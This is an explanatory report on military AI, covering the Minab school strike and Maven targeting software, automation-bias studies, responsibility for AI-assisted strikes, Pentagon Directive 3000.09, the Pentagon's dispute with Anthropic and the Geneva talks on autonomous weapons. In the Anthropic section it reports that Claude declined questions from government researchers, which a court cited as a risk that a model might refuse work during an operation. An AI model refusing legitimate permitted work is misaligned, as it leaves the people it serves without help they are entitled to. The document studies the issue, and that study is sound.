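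The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg that the strike followed from many small failures. The White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left little time to finish the target list. Maven cut much of the work on that list from hours to several minutes. For reasons the officials did not know, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in it, and that there was no evidence of an error in its software.

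No available evidence shows that AI chose the school, a point also made in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The wrong label was a years-old human error. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported former military officials' view that people were at fault. That is true of the label but doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake. If the later accounts are right, the software contributed by making the list quicker to prepare and by giving some users the impression that something else was checking it.

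The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, a separate safeguard, map civilian life around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. None of their members reviewed the Minab site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. At an hour per target, Centcom's one specialist would have needed 125 eight-hour days to review the first day's list. The officials could not say whether such a review would have saved the school.

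In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The investigators also believed that the missiles were aimed at the school itself and had not missed the base next door (The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)). The mission's findings are not binding. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, for which Centcom denies responsibility. No public account connects that strike to AI.

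### Why people trust the software

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of mistake. A person may follow a machine's wrong advice, as Lavender's reviewers risked doing, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as Centcom's staff seem to have done.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the second kind in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with students in a simple flight simulation. Students with ordinary instruments responded correctly to 97 per cent of events. Students who also had a computer to alert them responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events that the computer failed to report, although both groups could see the same accurate gauges.

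The largest experiment in a military setting is by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected how often people switched. A short course on a new targeting system might therefore teach an officer just enough to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

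In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the task more like a targeting decision. Participants saw images very briefly, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. They reversed their choice in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

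Even trained professionals can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Those given some deliberately wrong suggestions scored 73 per cent, while those given suggestions without errors scored 85 per cent. The trial was small and had nothing to do with war, but it tested experts in their own field.

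Evidence from 2026 is mostly legal analysis and accounts of the Iran war. Elisenda Calvet-Martínez and Andrea Farrés-Jiménez, whom Human Rights Watch cites, argued that the volume of machine recommendations can overwhelm operators and encourage them to do whatever is quickest. The Minab investigation is the closest to field evidence, though it comes second-hand from unnamed officials.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

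### The military case for these tools

People also kill civilians when they ignore accurate information from machines. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending as if to attack, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. If an army gave up such systems, tired and frightened people would still make the decisions, but with less information.

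Before Maven, much of that information went unused. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, said his people had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An officer who can see a drone feed, a map of nearby schools and the positions of friendly troops on one screen should be less likely to overlook civilians.

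Minab gives this argument some support. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some. Software can compare thousands of old database entries with recent satellite images without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. If such a function had been running in February, it might have flagged a football pitch on a naval base as an inconsistency.

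The software still makes many mistakes. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS analysts say Maven has improved dramatically since then.

Whether speed protects civilians depends on how an army uses the time it saves. A team that once needed four hours to prepare a target and now needs ten minutes could spend an extra hour checking each one and still handle more than three times as many. In Iran, by CSIS's estimate, the United States used Maven to strike ten times as many targets in a day as it previously could, while cutting the staff who specialised in civilian harm. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse a failure to take precautions.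 This seems right, at least for a planned opening attack whose date the attacker chose, though an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile has a much better excuse.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can understand and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argued that in that case it would be unjust to blame either of them, and that there is nobody else to blame.

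Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he asked who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target. The commander did not choose the victims and could not have foreseen the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would mean nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

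Both arguments concern machines that act on their own, but with decision-support systems a person always approves the strike. That person may become a scapegoat, blamed for a system that he or she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

A common reply is that existing law already covers the relevant people. Commanders must still verify their targets, and states remain liable for unlawful acts by their forces, whatever software they use. Under command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Designers may be liable for a defective product. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller add, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), that somebody decides how reliable a weapon must be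 before an army may use it, just as engineers decide how strong a bridge must be, and that whoever sets the standard too low can be held responsible.

The Lavender case, as +972 reported it, fits this reply well. Nobody could predict which names would be wrong, but the army knew that about one in ten would be. Whoever approved the list knowing this made a choice that an investigator could examine. The officer with 20 seconds is a better example of the weaker problem, in which a person is formally in charge but has little chance to exercise judgement.

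Minab fits neither philosopher's argument closely, since no learning machine is known to have behaved unpredictably. Instead, many people each did a little wrong. The analyst recorded the change in the wrong place, the database staff did not update the entry, the planners hurried, and some of the users thought Maven would catch mistakes, though its maker says it was never meant to. Such combinations of errors are common in large organisations, and adding an AI system creates another chance to misunderstand who is supposed to check.

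The legal reply also has weak points. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not apply when everyone made an honest mistake. American courts often protect military contractors that built what the government ordered. The UN mission's finding of recklessness might not be enough for a conviction everywhere, because many war-crimes laws require intent or knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

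### Who has been held to account

No officer is publicly known to have faced charges over a target that Lavender proposed. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly over attacks on civilians, but the case did not depend on the use of AI. Israel dismissed two officers within days after its forces killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen in April 2024, but such a quick response was unusual. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found 52 reported Israeli investigations into alleged abuses up to June 2025, of which 46 had been closed without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome.

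The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab or announced that it has disciplined anyone. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

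Accountability was not much better in earlier cases without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence staff had the wrong location for an arms agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. One intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. The military punished nobody for the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

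This record makes it hard to argue that AI is the reason nobody has been held accountable for Minab. Secrecy and a reluctance to punish one's own side are enough to explain it. AI could make such cases easier to investigate, since a system that handles a target on one screen, from first detection to final order, can log every step. But those logs wouldn't help parents in Minab as long as the Pentagon kept them secret.

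## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense, has set US policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. American officials often cite it when critics ask who controls such weapons. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the department to stricter limits through a contract, and the department responded by barring the company's products from military work.

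### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase goes back to the first version, the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and later co-wrote the study of automation bias in 9,000 adults, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

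A commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, time limit and kind of target, and nobody has to watch the weapon while it attacks. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the commander's limits, it has to break off or get new instructions from an operator. Its controls must show a trained operator what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear this up. The vagueness is useful in practice because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles can't give each one as much thought as a planned strike on a building deserves. But it also means that an outsider could rarely prove a breach.

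### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Before the armed forces put it into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to the software, the mission or the intended targets requires new approval.

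| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew can stop it | Autonomous but supervised and defensive | No |
| The same gun firing automatically at people | Autonomous | Yes |
| A drone that searches a valley for any enemy tank | Autonomous | Yes |
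| Software that proposes buildings for an officer to strike | Apparently not a weapon system | Directive doesn't apply |

The difference between the first and fourth rows depends on what counts as selecting a target under the directive. An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, even if software then guides a missile to each tank. Telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model does not count, because the operator has specified only a type of target.

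The exemption for defensive weapons covers only fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles or drones, and only if an operator can intervene. Devices that disable equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are also exempt. Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive altogether. Targeting software like Maven, which leaves the decision to a person, apparently does too. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the policy also fails to bind the CIA, although the agency has played an active part in using armed drones abroad.

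The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The duties to allow for human judgement, test the weapon and review its legality would still apply, because they also appear in other parts of the directive. But the reviews are the main way senior officials outside a weapons programme check that its developers have met these duties, so with a waiver the department would depend much more on the developers' word.

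### How much testing is enough

Developers must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Once a weapon is in service, the organisation that owns it must keep monitoring it and retest it if its software or surroundings change.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for unintended attacks to stay at "acceptable levels" and leaves officials to develop minimum standards of reliability. Proving that a weapon meets a strict standard would take many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 flawless trials. The result would hold only for conditions like those in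 the trials, and a major software update could mean repeating them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing by about half.

### The overdue revision

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for turning the department into "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). He also told officials to add permission for "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

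In April the armed forces revised their doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that fast wars and enemy AI could force the United States to adopt "completely autonomous systems", but that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe present practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

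On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December the department had apparently not published a revision. An internal memo of 30 November sets dates for building the new Autonomous Warfare Command, including 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead it. Vincent's (2026) account, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, does not mention a revised directive. The department may have changed the rule privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

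Trump's memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable, "steerable, and controllable", and commanders to remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not require the department to keep or drop the phrase about human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours the narrower change of updating the definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

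The delay matters because the Army wants to speed up autonomous fires and combat vehicles so that they enter service by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Any of these weapons that select their own targets would need both senior reviews under the 2023 text, unless an exemption or a waiver applied.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

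Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the department began using the company's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic accepted many military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

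Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include them. The department could therefore truthfully say it would follow its own policy and still refuse the promise Anthropic wanted.

On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused to give up the two limits. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began a day later, when the Pentagon was still using Claude as part of Maven.

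Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). He relied on two laws that let the government exclude suppliers it considers dangerous, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal court in California struck down the designation, which the government had made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

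On 25 September Anthropic lost the second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the government didn't need to show hostile intent. It relied partly on two incidents, one in which Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and one in which Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would break the terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

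The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive, despite having the same facts and record. The California court saw retaliation for public advocacy. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The department had skipped legally required procedures before the designation, but the majority considered the error harmless.

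By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the September ruling, and no further decision appears to have followed by early December. The California injunction still blocks one designation, while the other remains in force. A contractor has to remove Claude from its work for the Pentagon if a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

### The terms other companies accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, accepting the use of its models for all lawful purposes. According to the contract language OpenAI published, the department may not let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

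This limit resembles Anthropic's but is much weaker. The department's policy requires "appropriate" human judgement rather than human control of each attack, so using an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review might not break the contract. OpenAI did say its contract refers to the policies in force when it signed. If so, relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract's limit.

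OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety checks there and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. A model in the cloud can't steer a drone whose radio link is jammed, but it could still choose targets and send them to drones that have a working link. Cloud-only access therefore doesn't rule out autonomous attacks.

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses of its Grok models. With at least two willing suppliers, the department could replace Claude, though it would take time. Anthropic's refusal therefore did more to keep the company out of the uses it objected to than to prevent them.

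### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could veto the missions it disliked, commanders would have to plan around the private opinions of several companies. A veto would be most dangerous during an operation, when troops may already depend on the software.

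Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government. His main argument was that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. A developer has good reason to know how its model fails, so its judgement deserves weight. That judgement does not settle the matter, because the military may know more about how the model performs in a particular weapon.

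The surveillance limit depends less on technical knowledge. Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can lawfully buy data on Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. This is a reasonable political argument, but a company making it is asking for more than the law requires, and a defender of the government can fairly answer that Congress should change the law.

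A company has the right to refuse a sale, and the government has the right to buy elsewhere, so the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and hired OpenAI. It went further by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted other companies' use of Claude in their work for the military. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

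The case for that step depends on whether Anthropic could disrupt an operation under way. Trump's June memorandum addresses this danger more directly. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency could meet that requirement through contract terms and technical controls, without demanding that a supplier agree to every lawful use beforehand. But those measures would not stop a model from refusing a request because of its training, and the risk of such refusals was part of the appeals court's reasoning. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved the refusals cited in the case.

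### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic told the California court that once Claude runs on a classified government network, the company cannot see users' requests, shut the model down or alter it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

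This also weakens Anthropic's position, because the company wanted a promise that it would have struggled to check. If an officer used Claude to choose targets for a drone swarm, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak, a news report or a customer who asked for help. The company sometimes hears about planned uses, as its objection to a possible operation shows, but it can't count on that.

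A supplier that runs its model in its own cloud could see more of how it is used. With the customer's consent, software could flag requests that appear to break the contract, and staff with clearances could examine them. They could not lawfully tell the public what they found. A request to analyse a drone video may also look the same whether a person or a machine will choose the target. Even so, an unverifiable contract limit can have some value, because it gives officials a written reason to refuse an improper order and a whistleblower could point to a clear breach.

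### Who checks the directive, and who can change it

Directive 3000.09 is a form of operator monitoring, so almost all the evidence of compliance stays inside the department. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In August 2023 a defence official would say only that reviews had started and that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is understandable, but the public can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

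The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must also report to them regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Members of Congress can therefore ask about a revision that the public hasn't seen.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. The office that helps to teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The officials' answers show that people building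 military AI may not know who will monitor it once it is in use. They don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because most of the teams had taken at least first steps, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

The rule is also easy to change. The deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version, and the department can replace it without a vote in Congress. The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway, as Horowitz explained to Breaking Defense. Trump's June memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that went with it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove human control over steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which gave practical effect to a separate promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima.

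A law would be harder to undo. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write parts of the directive into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House version is less detailed and would have the Pentagon update its own directive. The Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would win final passage. Democrats take over the defence committees in January, which may improve the chances of a similar bill in 2027. But the Senate draft doesn't specify what human judgement would involve, so the Pentagon would still largely decide that.

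## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

A treaty would be harder to change than a Pentagon directive, and it could bind America's rivals. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or to strike soldiers and civilians alike. They now agree on roughly what an autonomous weapon is and on some principles for its use, but not on whether to write binding rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to produce a text.

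### From the first mandate to the failure of 2021

The CCW is a short framework agreement with separate protocols for particular weapons. In 1995, its members adopted a protocol against blinding lasers before any army had put them into wide use. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 and deals with unexploded munitions left after a war. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

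In November 2013, the parties agreed on their first mandate on autonomous weapons, which was only to hold a four-day informal meeting the following May to discuss the questions that the technology raised. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held more informal meetings before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Any party can take part in the group and, despite its name, many of the participants are diplomats.

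In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and that people must remain responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles aren't binding, and they don't specify what a person has to do before or during an attack. Even so, they were difficult to agree on. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session at which the two countries objected to references to human control.

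Dozens of states went to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 hoping for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, the United States and others resisted, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify what international law requires. Switzerland complained afterwards that some countries were misusing the consensus rule. The conference sent the subject back to the experts without setting them a particular goal. It told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

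By 2023 the group agreed that states should limit the types of target these weapons attack, how long they operate, and over how wide an area. Fourteen delegations, most of them Latin American, went much further and proposed a complete draft treaty, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists as "Protocol VI".

That November the parties gave the experts a new three-year mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The mandate allowed Austria to work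 towards a treaty while Türkiye maintained that the talks should never lead to one.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most states that want a treaty, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross, propose one with two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and the second would allow the rest under conditions. For example, the ban might cover a drone that searches a whole city for hours and attacks anything its software classes as hostile. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal, but its crew might have to limit where and for how long it fires automatically.

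The group's draft of 18 December 2025 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

How much such a treaty would change the law depends on what it bans. Inherently indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, so a ban on autonomous weapons of that kind would mainly add clarity. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That would be new law, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets under existing rules. The December draft came close to this by recommending that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", though its stated reason was civilian safety.

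### The last week of the expert group

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that morning's meeting, records his explanation of each change.

His largest concession was to drop a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it is treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He therefore left the subject to any future negotiation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand were among those who regretted or criticised the deletion.

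Several states that wanted strong rules said the draft was the least they could accept. Brazil called any further dilution "untenable". Norway said the chair had found "a razor-thin landing zone" and added that it would struggle to accept a weaker text. The text became weaker on the Friday, but both countries still joined the consensus. They had good reason to, because a failed session would have left them with nothing to build on. A government that wants no treaty loses much less if talks fail, so the consensus rule gives it the stronger bargaining position.

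The delegates were still working on Friday evening when in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting within its official dates. He therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

### What changed between December and September

The December draft opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any clause could therefore be dropped at the last minute, and several were. The right-hand column below is based on what the chair, the delegations and Human Rights Watch reported about the final text.

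| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapon | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention | Yes, with the words "is capable of" and a new sentence on chosen groups of targets |
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | States may not use them | Yes, though Brazil found the language weaker |
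| Weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | States may not use them | No |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | No |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| The law that users must obey | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law that applies in armed conflict |
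| Ethics | The chain of command should give it "due regard" | No |
| Changes that a weapon makes to its own mission | Nothing significant without a person | No |
| Legal review of a modified weapon | States should review changes with a significant effect | No |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | No |
| Bias in software and data | States should reduce it | Yes |
| Responsibility | Stays with people and states | Yes |

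Delegations praised the definition more than anything else in the report. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended. A drone with a self-targeting mode counts even if its makers expected a pilot to fly it. A ship's gun that navies have used for decades also counts, so no treaty could sensibly ban everything that fits the definition.

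He also explained that the new sentence on groups of targets follows the Pentagon's distinction between picking out a particular enemy formation, which counts as a human choice of target, and naming only a class of vehicle, which does not. The United States could therefore apparently accept the definition without changing its own.

On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to apply "human" to both "control" and "judgement". The chair and several delegations afterwards used the phrase "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only "judgement", so a government could argue that technical limits inside a weapon count as control. Türkiye put on record that the text does not require constant, direct human control at every phase. Human Rights Watch also criticised a narrowing from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. The chair's phrase, "international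 law applicable in armed conflict", is slightly wider, because many states hold that human rights law also applies in war.

### The four words that came and went

Human Rights Watch lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the references dropped from the final report. Brazil said that all previous drafts had contained the requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability. The December draft contains none of the four words. In January, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reported that some participants had noticed the gap and wanted the language restored.

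Supporters at first got much of what they wanted. According to Ireland, the chair's draft of 5 June recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. By 3 September explainability was no longer listed with them, and Chile complained about this at that afternoon's meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The other three were removed on the last day of talks. On this point the final report is no weaker than the December draft, but supporters lost everything they had gained since then.

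There is a legal argument for leaving the words out. Humanitarian law requires a commander to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, but its treaties don't require a weapon to be "traceable", and in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms as agreed law. The United States said on 3 September that its main concern was to separate what the law already requires from what it does not. States also have different treaty obligations. Türkiye, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it said that accepting the report did not mean that its rules bind every state as customary law.

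That argument explains why a state would refuse to call traceability an existing duty. It doesn't explain why the group could not recommend traceability as good practice, since the report also contains measures that are not law. The loss matters for responsibility because Leo XIV's encyclical demands traceability of every AI system in war. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could reconstruct what the Russian drone was looking for only because its data was unencrypted. A duty of traceability would require armies to keep such records.

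### Who asked for the cuts

The Washington Post published the most detailed account, which the Indian news agency IANS summarised. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room. Citing documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks, the Post reported that the two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the provision on ethics, and a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

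The December draft does not specifically require a person to review each target shortly before the attack. It asks only for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular about the effects of identifying, selecting and attacking targets. A weapon could hardly operate autonomously if a person had to review each target just before the attack, so governments that want such weapons were bound to resist that requirement. A looser reading, in which an officer checks a list of targets before launch, would have been much easier for them to accept. It would also have addressed the hurried approvals that Israeli officers described in the Lavender case, although decision-support software itself falls outside the definition.

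Responsibility for the other cuts is less certain. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, so there may have been others. Austria blamed "a few delegations" without naming them. China had told the meeting on 3 September that the draft still did not address some of its concerns, and India wanted more work on the measures to reduce risk.

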